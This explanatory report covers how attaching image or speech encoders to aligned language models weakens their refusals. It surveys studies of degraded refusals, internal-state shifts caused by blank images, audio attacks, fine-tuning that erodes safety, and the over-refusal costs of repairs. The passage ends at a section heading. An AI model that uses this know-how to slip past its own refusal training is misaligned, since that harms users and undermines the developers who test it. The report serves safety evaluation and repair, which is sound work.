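# Who must retest safety when an encoder is attached to an aligned language model

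## How an encoder is attached to a language model, and who is involved

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Developers who want a model that also accepts photographs or speech usually attach an encoder to an existing language model, called the backbone, rather than train a new model from scratch. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a sound recording into vectors (lists of numbers) that another network can process. Often one organisation publishes the language model, another publishes the encoder, and a third joins them and releases the combination.

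The publisher of the language model has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests and tested how reliably it refuses them. Those tests used text and were run before the combined model existed. Combined models often refuse less reliably than the language models they were built from. Finding out whether a particular one does requires a retest, which is a new safety evaluation run after the encoder is attached. Who must run it is partly a legal question and partly an engineering one, since much depends on what the attachment changes inside the model.

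### How a model learns to refuse

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open model, which are the billions of numbers set during training. After its initial training on large amounts of text, such a model only continues the text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer adds that tendency later. For the purposes of retesting, an aligned model is one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

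The later training commonly has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and for a harmful request the good answer is a refusal. Preference training follows, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, the researchers had the model answer each harmful request three times. When it both refused and complied, they used the refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe reply as the rejected one. They also added short harmless requests with the same openings ("Write...", "Explain..."), because otherwise nearly every short request in the safety data would have been paired with a refusal.

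What a model refuses depends heavily on which examples it was trained on and in what proportions. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, a model trained with SFT alone on the best-quality data wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests. DPO reduced this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test.

The refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and they are not especially robust. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusals into open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. No method met all three of their goals: refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and the ability to correct refusals with small edits.

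Developers measure refusals during training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used collections of harmful prompts such as HarmBench to test its fully open model *Olmo 3* (2025) after SFT, after DPO and in its final version. The prompts were all text because Olmo 3 accepts only text.

### From picture to prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. The backbone then processes the sequence of vectors. Attaching an encoder means adding other vectors to that sequence.

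Most open models attach an encoder in the way that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced with a model named LLaVA. An encoder g, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, turns the image X into a set of vectors Z = g(X). These vectors are the wrong length for the language model, so an adapter, the trained part between the two networks, converts them. In the first LLaVA, the adapter was a single matrix W, giving H = WZ, where each vector in H is as long as a word vector.

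The successor, LLaVA-1.5, is still a common test model. Its encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 pixels wide, producing the 576 visual tokens listed in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). Its adapter is a small two-layer network that converts vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The adapter has about 21 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the backbone.

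The last step is to concatenate the text and image vectors. *gpt-oss-vl-exp*, a hobby project that adds image input to one of OpenAI's open models, splits the prompt at an image marker, converts the text on either side into vectors and puts the image vectors in between. The backbone needs no new components and predicts the next word from the whole sequence. But during refusal training, the backbone received only vectors from its finite word table. An adapter can output any vector in the same space, including ones that no text prompt can produce.

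Some models take in image vectors outside the prompt. Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, feeds them into cross-attention layers throughout the language model, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. Sound is handled much like images, except that a recording produces a great many vectors, which the adapter often has to condense. The adapter in *Sunflower-Speech*, a speech model for Ugandan languages, stacks them eight at a time.

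### The two training stages

A new adapter produces vectors that the backbone cannot use. The first training stage fixes this using pictures with captions. The encoder and backbone are frozen, meaning their weights do not change, and training adjusts only the adapter until the backbone can reproduce the caption from the adapter's output. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 such pairs. In the hobby project, the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right words, fell from 7.52 to 1.13 in 1,250 steps.

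The second stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on questions about images paired with full answers. The LLaVA-1.5 mix has 665,000 of these examples. The developer usually trains the backbone as well as the adapter, and *V-GIFT* (2026) notes that some recipes also train the encoder. Speech models train on transcription, translation and spoken questions instead. Newer recipes are longer but still use captions and instructions. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), for example, has four stages and adds millions of video captions.

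Neither stage of the standard recipe contains safety training for the new input. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) make this point about open models generally in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, and attribute the combined model's refusals to training its backbone received earlier. They add that nearly every reply in the instruction data complies with the request, so the second stage also trains the model to comply.

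To test that explanation, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with plain refusals, mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples and trained LLaVA-1.5 a little further. The success rate of attacks from one image-based test set fell from 96% to 6%, although the added data contained no harmful images or requests. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which is a crude method. The model still answered about 90% of harmless text questions that sound dangerous, so it had not begun to refuse everything. They conclude that instruction tuning obscures the backbone's safety training but does not erase it.

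Developers can thus train a model for safety on images, sometimes with few resources, by mixing this training into the second stage or adding it after release. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, had already recommended including safety in every stage, or at least in the last.

### Frozen backbone, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Training recipes differ in how much of the language model they allow to change, which determines how much of the original safety testing still applies.

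With a frozen backbone, the language model keeps all its original weights. A recent example is autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b*, which joins a transplanted vision encoder to gpt-oss-120b, an open text model from OpenAI, and trains only the connector between them. If the prompt contains no image, the adapter contributes nothing, so the answers are the same as before, provided that the settings and any standing instructions are also the same. The model card, the description published with the model, has the note "text ability preserved (LLM frozen)" beside a coding test score, but it gives no results on refusals. OpenAI's text tests would remain good evidence about text-only use of this model. They are no evidence about prompts with images, because the image vectors affect the computation of every word that follows them, and *MMAligner* (2026) reports lower refusal rates when the same unsafe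 requests come with images.

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, U and V, whose product is added to it, so the effective weights become W + UV. The second stage can use either LoRA or full training; *SVIT* (2023) implemented both on LLaVA. In the hobby project, the LoRA matrices hold 8 million weights and the adapter 16.5 million, together 0.12% of the total. Switching the LoRA off restores the original frozen backbone, but it can also worsen the model's answers. Asked about a map, the model correctly named the United States with the LoRA on, but invented geography and fell into a loop with it off. While the LoRA is on, text-only prompts also pass through the altered weights, so the backbone's old text results no longer strictly apply.

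Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of the backbone. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a family of video and image models from Ai2, most of them built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Training changed every parameter of the encoder, adapter and backbone from the first stage on. Such training keeps the architecture and most of the vocabulary, but any of the original weights may change. Ai2 knew that this could damage what the backbone had learned and made about a tenth of the training mix text-only, with the stated aim of preserving language ability. Only a test of the finished model, with text as well as images, can establish whether refusals also survive.

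### Who supplies which part

Several organizations can be involved, as the Molmo2 models show. The model card for the 8-billion-parameter version, as copied on Red Hat AI's *Molmo2-8B* page, lists Qwen3-8B as the language model and Google's SigLIP 2 as the vision encoder. Ai2 attached the encoder to the language model.

Speech models follow the same pattern. In December 2025, the company Ultravox (2025) announced version 0.7 of its speech model. Earlier versions used Meta's Llama as the backbone, but for this one the company chose GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, because it was better at following instructions and using tools. According to the Ultravox model card, the encoder comes from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, and training changes the encoder and the adapter while the language model stays frozen. Training also pushes the combined model to give the same word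 probabilities as the text backbone. That gives some reason to hope that refusals carry over to speech, but the card reports only capability scores and one overall figure from a mixed voice benchmark, with no separate score for refusals. On the previous version's card, *Model Card for Ultravox*, the company noted that it had applied no preference tuning.

A*STAR, a public research agency in Singapore, is more explicit. It warns that its speech model MERaLiON-3-10B, which uses Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base model, "has not been specifically aligned for safety", and adds that developers and users are responsible for their own safety fine-tuning. The previous version carried the same warning even though its backbone was the instruction-tuned Gemma, according to the card in *MLX Port for Apple Silicon*.

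Attaching an encoder can cost very little. The hobby project took one weekend and about $20.50, and an AI coding agent wrote the code. The organisation that attaches the encoder may also have built it. InternVL (2025) attached its own encoder to language models from Alibaba and OpenAI.

The technical and legal discussion below uses a simple case with four separate parties. Company A, the base developer, trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests, tests it with text and publishes the weights. Company C publishes an image encoder. The encoder outputs vectors, not text, so C has no answers to check for refusals. B, the integrator, downloads both, trains an adapter and publishes the combined model under its own name. B may be a research institute, a start-up or one person working alone. D, the deployer, builds a product on B's model, such as a customer-service assistant that accepts photographs.

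A business in D's position could end up with a product that relies on a different A's refusal training, without having changed anything itself. Ultravox, for example, says thousands of businesses have built voice agents on its model. When it changed the backbone, it gave them eleven days before the new version became the default, and agents whose owners had not specified a version would switch automatically. It advised customers to start testing early because they might have to adjust their prompts.

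Each party has seen something the others have not. A knows how the refusals came about but not which encoders others will attach. B is the first to have the combined model, and D is the first to see it with real instructions and real users. Legal categories, such as the "provider" in the EU AI Act, do not correspond exactly to these four parties. Which parties must test the text answers, the answers to images, and the finished product?

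## How adding vision weakens refusals

Adding an image encoder can weaken a model's refusals in two ways. Training on image data changes the backbone's weights, and the model may then refuse less even when a user sends only text. An image in the prompt can also move the model's internal state away from the states in which it learned to refuse, even when the backbone's weights are unchanged from the base developer's release.

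Sending the same text to the backbone and the combined model, without an image, measures the effect of the new weights. Sending the combined model the same request with and without an image measures the effect of the image, since the weights stay the same. Some early results compare the backbone on text with the combined model on text plus an image, so they can't separate the two effects.

### Weaker refusals on text alone

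In 2024, Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built on. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, and early vision-language models from the Qwen and InternLM families with their underlying chat models. They asked 40 harmful questions, both plainly and with jailbreak prompts (texts written to get around refusals), and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. Every vision-language model gave more harmful answers than the language model it was built on. LLaVA gave 6% more than Vicuna on the plain questions and 27.5% more with the jailbreak prompts. But every prompt to a vision-language model included an image, and the researchers used a blank white image to approximate a text-only prompt. A blank image can itself change refusals, so these figures do not isolate the effect of training.

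Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave the same text, without images, to each language model and to the vision-language model built on it. On 200 unsafe questions from the XSTest test set, Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on Vicuna, failed to refuse 26.5%. On a set of blunt harmful instructions, the rise was smaller, from 3.3% to 6.5%. On the same instructions, Meta's Llama 2 failed to refuse 0%, and MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama 2, failed to refuse 19%. Since no image was involved, the changed weights must be the cause.

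LLaVA refused fewer unsafe questions when Zong and colleagues trained it with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. The LoRA version failed to refuse 31% of them. Zong and colleagues suspected that LoRA learns more from a small number of bad examples. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 247 items in LLaVA's training data as unsafe. After they removed these items and trained again, the model failed to refuse 22.5% of the unsafe questions with full fine-tuning and 21.5% with LoRA, both still more than twice Vicuna's rate.

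The most detailed study of this loss is Lee, Kim and colleagues' *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. They started from Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, and added vision using the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Before training, they checked every question and answer with a newer version of Llama Guard and every picture with a detector for sexual images, and discarded any example that either one flagged. During training, they tested the model every 400 steps on two sets of harmful text requests and three sets of image-based ones, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

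The harmful-response rate on text rose from 10.4% for the original Llama 2 Chat to 54.4% for the combined model. The combined model's rate on the image tests was 96.2%, which has no baseline because Llama 2 Chat cannot take images. With Vicuna, the rate on text rose similarly, from 11.6% to 58.7%.

Ordinary capability tests would not have detected the change. The model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after vision was added. But besides answering more harmful requests, the model refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama 2 Chat refused 68% of these, and the combined model refused 19.6%. The model had therefore lost some excessive caution and become more willing to answer in general, including when requests were harmful.

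This helps explain why the filtering failed. A filter removes examples with harmful content but leaves the bias towards compliance that Wang and colleagues blame for the loss. To look for the cause inside the model, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to the old and new versions and compared their hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as the most important for recognising malicious requests.

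The drop in similarity is weak evidence by itself, since the deepest layers changed even more. In a second, more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen. With all layers trainable, the harmful-response rate on text was 58.6% in this comparison. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered it to 41.3%, while freezing the layers before or after them raised it slightly. So layers 6 to 14 carry some of the refusal behaviour, but freezing them prevented less than half of the loss of refusals caused by the training. With images, freezing them only lowered the rate from 97.3% to 91.5%.

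Freezing the whole language model during vision training preserves its refusals of text-only requests. *PolyJailbreak* (2025), a study of attacks on image models, reports that Llama 3.2-Vision, which was trained this way, kept those refusals. LLaVA answered markedly more harmful requests than Vicuna, the language model it was built on, when both were given the same text.

### How an image shifts the internal state

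Liu, Shang and colleagues give the best-known account of the image's own effect in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Findings of ACL 2025). They studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, ShareGPT4V, all built on the language model Vicuna. Their main test set pairs 1,110 malicious requests with harmless pictures that aren't needed to answer them. They sent each request in five forms and had another language model judge whether each answer was safe.

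| What LLaVA-1.5-7B received | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Request and original picture | 61.53% |
| Request and blank picture | 56.87% |
| Request and picture covered in noise | 57.21% |
| Request and written caption of the picture | 5.52% |
| Request alone | 1.91% |

All five runs used the same weights. Refusals weakened because the prompt contained image vectors at all, and the content of the picture made little difference. A blank image did nearly as much damage as the original, while a caption carrying much of the same information did very little. Liu and colleagues treat the text-only runs as a measurement of the backbone, which is not quite right because LLaVA's training had already altered Vicuna's weights. On these requests, at least, the altered model still refused almost everything when it received only text.

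The researchers attribute the weaker refusals to the encoder and the language model being trained separately, which leaves image vectors in a different region of the space from word vectors. In their account, the language model learned to refuse in the region that text occupies, and an image moves its hidden state out of that region. To check this, they took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts its reply, and reduced it to two dimensions for plotting. Prompts with images and prompts without them formed separate clusters.

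Separate clusters show that the states differ, which does not prove that the difference causes harmful answers. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to undo the shift. They ran a request without any image, giving a hidden state h_t, and with a meaningless image, giving h_c. The difference h_t − h_c estimates the effect of removing an image that carries no information. They added this difference to h_o, the state produced by the real picture:

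h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and h* is the corrected state. Ideally, h* keeps the information about what the picture shows without the effect of having a picture present. One version calculates the difference separately for each request, and another needs less computation because it uses one typical direction for a whole dataset.

LLaVA-7B's harmful-response rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15% with the separate calculation and to 5.41% with the shared direction. For the larger LLaVA, the rate fell from 31.8% to 0.79%, about the same as with text alone. The method changes no weights, so the model must still have been able to refuse. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability dropped by about two points. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues also found that the correction works best when applied to all 32 layers. Applying it only to layers 5 to 24 left the rate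 at 16.94%.

This is good evidence for the account in LLaVA, but all three models share a backbone family and a training recipe. Whoever runs the model also has to apply the repair to its internal computation each time, so anyone who downloads the published weights gets the model without it.

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, however, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that a refusal direction calculated from text alone also applies to images in the newer models Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. A refusal direction is the average hidden state for text requests that the model refuses, minus the average for those it accepts. When the researchers strengthened this direction inside the model, unsafe images led to more refusals than safe ones in the vast majority of layers.

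An image also shifts the internal state of these current models, but the shift can be towards refusal whatever the picture shows, which can make a model stricter. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3, where safe and unsafe pictures both fell well on the refusal side, the opposite of what happens in LLaVA. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for it much as Liu and colleagues had, by subtracting the average state that plain coloured pictures produce. Safe and unsafe pictures then separated properly, and the full method raised Qwen3-VL's refusals on a video attack test by 59.4%.

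Models also differ in how clearly they separate the states associated with refusing and answering. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found these states clearly separated in Qwen3-VL, less so in LLaVA-1.6, and rather entangled in Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision. A correction along a single direction may work well on one of these models and poorly on another.

### Hazards that exist only in the combination

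Some dangerous prompts contain nothing that the backbone's text training could have taught it to catch. For example, the question "Can I cross now?" and a picture of a red traffic light are each harmless alone, but together they call for a warning.

In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of such prompts that differ as little as possible. In 57 pairs, one word of the question changes ("behind the railing" or "beyond the railing"), and in 60 pairs, one small region of the picture changes. They asked three models a yes-or-no question about whether each combination of question and picture was safe. For the picture pairs, they also asked a simple question about what was visible, such as whether the light was red.

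The models classified an unsafe picture as safe in 78 cases, but in 61 of those they correctly answered the question about its contents, so most failures did not come from misreading the picture. To find out where the information was lost, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied hidden states from the safe run into the unsafe run, one place at a time, and checked when the answer flipped. The information that determines the answer is in the edited part of the picture in the early layers, in the text after the picture in the middle layers, and in the final token from a particular layer onwards. When a model identified a hazard but still classified the picture as safe, the information had mostly failed to pass from the picture to the text after it.

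Increasing that text's attention to the relevant parts of the picture recovered 32 of 59 such missed hazards, compared with 18 for the best alternative tested. The same three stages appeared in two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer. The experiments measured yes-or-no judgements, and a model that judges a situation correctly might still give dangerous advice when asked for help. Even so, they show a failure that has little to do with lost refusal training. The base developer could not have found it with text tests, because a text prompt either states the hazard or omits it.

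### What repairs achieve, and what they cost

Safety training on images usually uses VLGuard, a dataset that Zong and colleagues made for this purpose. Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 question-answer pairs. The answers to harmful questions are refusals that give reasons.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of using such data. For preference training, they switched from Llama 2 Chat to Tulu 2, which has the same architecture, because Meta had already trained Llama 2 Chat with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and that would have made the results harder to interpret. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) as their form of RLHF.

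| Model and repair | Harmful responses, text | Harmful responses, images | Harmless questions refused | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat with vision, no repair | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed into the second stage | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| VLGuard after the second stage | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tulu 2 with vision, no repair | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
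| DPO with text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| DPO with image preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

Mixing VLGuard into the ordinary training almost eliminated harmful answers to images without reducing accuracy, but the model still answered 44.8% of harmful text requests. An integrator who tested this model only with pictures would think it safe. Preference training on text improved the text results but left the image results nearly as bad as before. In both cases the safety training worked mainly on the kind of input it contained, which fits the idea that refusals learned in one region of the internal space do not automatically extend to another.

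Running VLGuard afterwards fixed both problems, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. Its accuracy fell to 42.3%, which probably overstates the damage. The model lost only about three to five points on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, which has two possible answers per question, it fell from 61.2% to 2%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had more likely begun to refuse, or to answer in a form the scoring did not recognise, than lost its ability to interpret pictures.

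Lee and colleagues recommend merging instead. They took the over-cautious model and a second copy with extra training on conversations about images, and averaged their weights:

θ = αθ_safe + (1 − α)θ_helpful

With α at 0.4, the merged model gave harmful responses to 0.3% of text requests and 0.7% of image requests, and scored 61.6% on the image questions. Merging requires only the two finished models and no further training. The researchers chose 0.4 because it did best on these same benchmarks, so results on new tests may be somewhat worse. The trade-off was also worse on Vicuna. The merged model refused 31.1% of harmless questions, compared with 92.8% for the over-cautious version, but its accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 61.1% for the unrepaired model.

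Wang and colleagues tested whether safety training needs harmful pictures and questions, which an integrator might find expensive and unpleasant to collect. They trained LLaVA on refusals of harmless medical questions. They also altered VLGuard to see which of its features matter, replacing its harmful pictures with random harmless ones, cutting the reasoned refusals to a single sentence and removing the harmless questions. Across four LLaVA models and two image attack tests, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time after almost every change. The exception was one model trained with the replacement pictures, on which 38.4% of the attacks in one test succeeded.

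The proportion of refusals in the training data mattered far more. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples that normally accompany VLGuard, about two thirds of the remaining conversations were refusals. After training on them, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 99% of harmful text questions but answered only 52% of harmless ones.

An integrator does not need curated malicious data to defend against these image attacks, but such data works better against unsafe text questions. Training on refusals of harmless medical questions raised Yi-VL-6B's refusal rate on unsafe text questions from 41.5% to 67%, while training on VLGuard raised it to 93%. For a LLaVA model based on Mistral, the rate rose from 58.5% to 65.5% with the medical refusals and to 89.5% with VLGuard. Some of VLGuard's advantage comes from greater strictness, since it also made the models refuse more harmless questions. XSTest contains only text,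 so it does not measure whether a repaired model refuses harmless requests that include an image.

Later methods aim to change less of the model. *One Anchor for All* (2026) describes a repair that trains only a small set of neurons that handle safety across languages and input types. The repair largely preserved general ability and did not significantly increase refusals of harmless image questions. Training on safety data in English alone also improved refusals in other languages.

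### Whether current models still lose their refusals

Nearly all the figures so far come from models with around 7 billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024. Measurements from 2026 on newer open models are more mixed, and in several of these models refusals hold up well.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 472 harmful requests, presenting each request with no picture, a blank one, a harmless one, a harmful one and several others. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97% as plain text and 98.1% with a harmful picture, and Google's Gemma-4-31B rose from 94.5% to 99.5%. Other models refused less often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 90.7% to 76.9%, and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking from 79.2% to 67.8%.

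Refusals were much less dependable when the harm was in the picture and the question was neutral. In those cases, the models refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of the time. They refused more often when the harmful request was written in the picture, presumably because they could read it. Li and colleagues concluded that whether a model refuses depends mainly on the text.

Their internal measurements are consistent with this. They found an average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, that drive refusals of harmful text. When they held these neurons at their activation levels for safe requests, refusals fell by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful pictures, the same search found at most nine neurons and sometimes none, and suppressing them had no consistent effect. This difference between text and pictures also appeared in models that their developers describe as multimodal from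 the start, so joining an encoder to a finished language model cannot be the only cause.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, say this conclusion about text is incorrect. They attached a blank white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, none of which mention a picture. They tested 17 open models, five of them with their reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. The blank picture clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven.

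Their measure combines both kinds of request. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, the refusal threshold is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into units of the normal distribution. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful and 40% of the harmless requests, which gives a threshold of −0.52. With the blank picture it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, and the threshold fell to about −1.25. The small gain in safety came with a great many needless refusals. MiMo-VL-7B, with its reasoning mode off, moved the other way, from refusing 93.9% of harmful requests to 69.6%. Mistral's Pixtral-12B went from 48.2% to 23.8%.

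The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their data. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B with a blank picture and found that refusals of harmful requests rose only slightly, from about 97% to 98.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests, and the picture raised refusals of those from 50.3% to 77.6%. The model already refused nearly every blatantly harmful request, so a change in its refusal threshold would be visible only on requests nearer the borderline. Li and colleagues are right that the wording decides most clear-cut cases, but Zhang and colleagues have the stronger case on whether the picture matters in general, because even a blank one changed so many answers.

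They also tested whether longer prompts caused the effect. In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear effect, neutral text of the same length did not reproduce it. When they stopped MiMo-VL from attending to the blank picture, its refusals of harmful requests returned to 96%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured the average change that the picture made to the hidden state at the last token, then added that change to text-only prompts. This raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 44 to 65 out of 100. Liu and colleagues found the same sort of shift in LLaVA, but in Qwen3-VL-8B it leads to more refusals.

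Whether adding a picture makes a model refuse more or less depends on its training at least as much as on its design. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had released. When a blank picture was added, the version trained on cleaned data went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%, while the version with VLGuard mixed into its training refused more. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B also diverged, with the standard one refusing more and the reasoning one refusing less. An integrator cannot predict whether a new combination will refuse more or less from the backbone's text results, or even from tests of a sibling model.

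Neither 2026 study tested the original text backbones, so we can't tell from them how much vision training changed text refusals in these newer models. The direct evidence that it weakens them is still the older work on LLaVA, MiniGPT and related models. Companies such as Alibaba and Google attached encoders to their own language models and could add safety training, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when an outside integrator follows the standard recipe, which includes no safety training.

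A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in conversation may not do so in other uses. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary questions about pictures with grounding tasks, in which the model has to locate something in the picture. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3-VL refused 78% of the questions but only 9.7% of the grounding tasks. Adding a safety instruction at the start of the prompt raised refusals to as much as 98.5% for questions and 39.5% for grounding tasks. It also made the model refuse up to 43.7% of harmless questions, up from none without the instruction.

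## How adding speech and sound weakens refusals

Adding sound can weaken a model's refusals in the same two ways as adding pictures. Training changes the model's weights, and the audio input shifts its internal state. Fewer studies cover sound, but one directly compares audio models with text models on the same questions.

### Spoken and typed requests

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (NAACL 2025), Yang, Qu and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, two sizes of the open model SALMONN, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked harmful questions in typed and spoken form, combined typed questions with meaningless sound, and tried attacks designed for speech.

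For the first setting, they converted 350 harmful questions into speech with Google's text-to-speech system, asked each one five times and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. On average, the four open models gave a harmful answer to 69.14% of the spoken questions in at least one of the five attempts. Counting every attempt separately lowers the average to 51.4%. The table below uses this stricter count, and all its prompts asked for detailed steps.

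| Model | Text backbone, typed | Audio model, typed | Audio model, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.09% | 19.49% | 56.65% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.09% | 10.93% | 28.11% |
| SALMONN-7B | 61.68% | 50.46% | 52.06% |
| SALMONN-13B | 61.77% | 62.57% | 68.76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 0.11% | 0.44% |

The first two columns show the effect of the training, and the last two show the effect of speaking the question. In both Qwen models, speaking the question raised the rate more than the training did. The SALMONN results are weak evidence about lost refusals, because Vicuna, the language model SALMONN is built on, already answered more than 60% of these prompts. SALMONN-7B gave fewer harmful answers than its underlying language model, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its many irrelevant replies.

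Gemini refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Yang and colleagues suggest that Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start and added a separate safety filter, but they could not verify the claim about training. However, an attack designed for speech got harmful answers to 70.67% of 50 questions, compared with 27.33% when the same attack was typed.

In the remaining setting, the researchers typed the harmful question and attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. This raised the share of questions that Qwen-Audio answered by up to 32.58 percentage points. Noise affected all four open models, while silence mainly affected the two from Alibaba. A test that uses typed prompts without audio would miss this effect. A blank picture has a similar effect on many vision models.

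Not every model gives more harmful answers to speech than to text. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on the newer Qwen2.5-Omni in a second paper, *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. The model gave harmful answers to 10% of spoken requests and 13.09% of typed ones.

### Harmless recordings that undo refusals

A model that reliably refuses harmful spoken requests can stop doing so after a little more training. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained three such models on harmless recordings: Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. All three were finished audio models, so the study is only indirect evidence about attaching an encoder for the first time. It is closer to a deployer adapting an integrator's model to the deployer's own recordings.

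The researchers froze each encoder and trained the backbone with LoRA. Their main dataset contains 6,083 spoken factual questions in 11 English accents. Two others contain general-knowledge questions, and the fourth is for training step-by-step reasoning. To test the models, they converted 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from another collection to speech. They used an automatic classifier to judge the answers.

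The researchers suspected that training on harmless recordings weakens refusals more when the recordings resemble harmful requests. To test this, they measured the distance from each harmless recording to its nearest harmful request and trained the model on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%. They compared transcripts to measure closeness in meaning, and used an encoder sensitive to voice and recording conditions to measure closeness in sound. A third measure used Whisper's encoder, which captures both meaning and sound. The selected recordings look innocent to a human reader. For example, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was among the closest to a harmful request by the Whisper measure.

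These are the harmful-response rates on AdvBench after training on a quarter of the main dataset:

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Closest in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% | 34.62% | 33.08% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 20.19% | 2.88% | 21.35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 9.42% | 23.46% | 30.09% |

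The 87.12% rate is a worst case. A developer who picked the same amount of data at random would have seen almost no change in Kimi-Audio's rate. On the second test collection, the rate for the worst-affected model rose only from 14.16% to 26.3%. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the same training recordings, the AdvBench rate was 0.96%, lower than before any training. But random data still raised the rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, test and amount of data, and training on a random three quarters of the dataset raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 32.69%. Further training on ordinary recordings usually weakens refusals, by an amount that is hard to predict.

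Training on the reasoning dataset did much less harm. Audio Flamingo 3 never rose above 8.27% on AdvBench, and Qwen2.5-Omni never rose above 1.15%. Roh and colleagues think the reasoning steps give the model a chance to correct itself after starting to comply.

### Why the encoder and adapter matter

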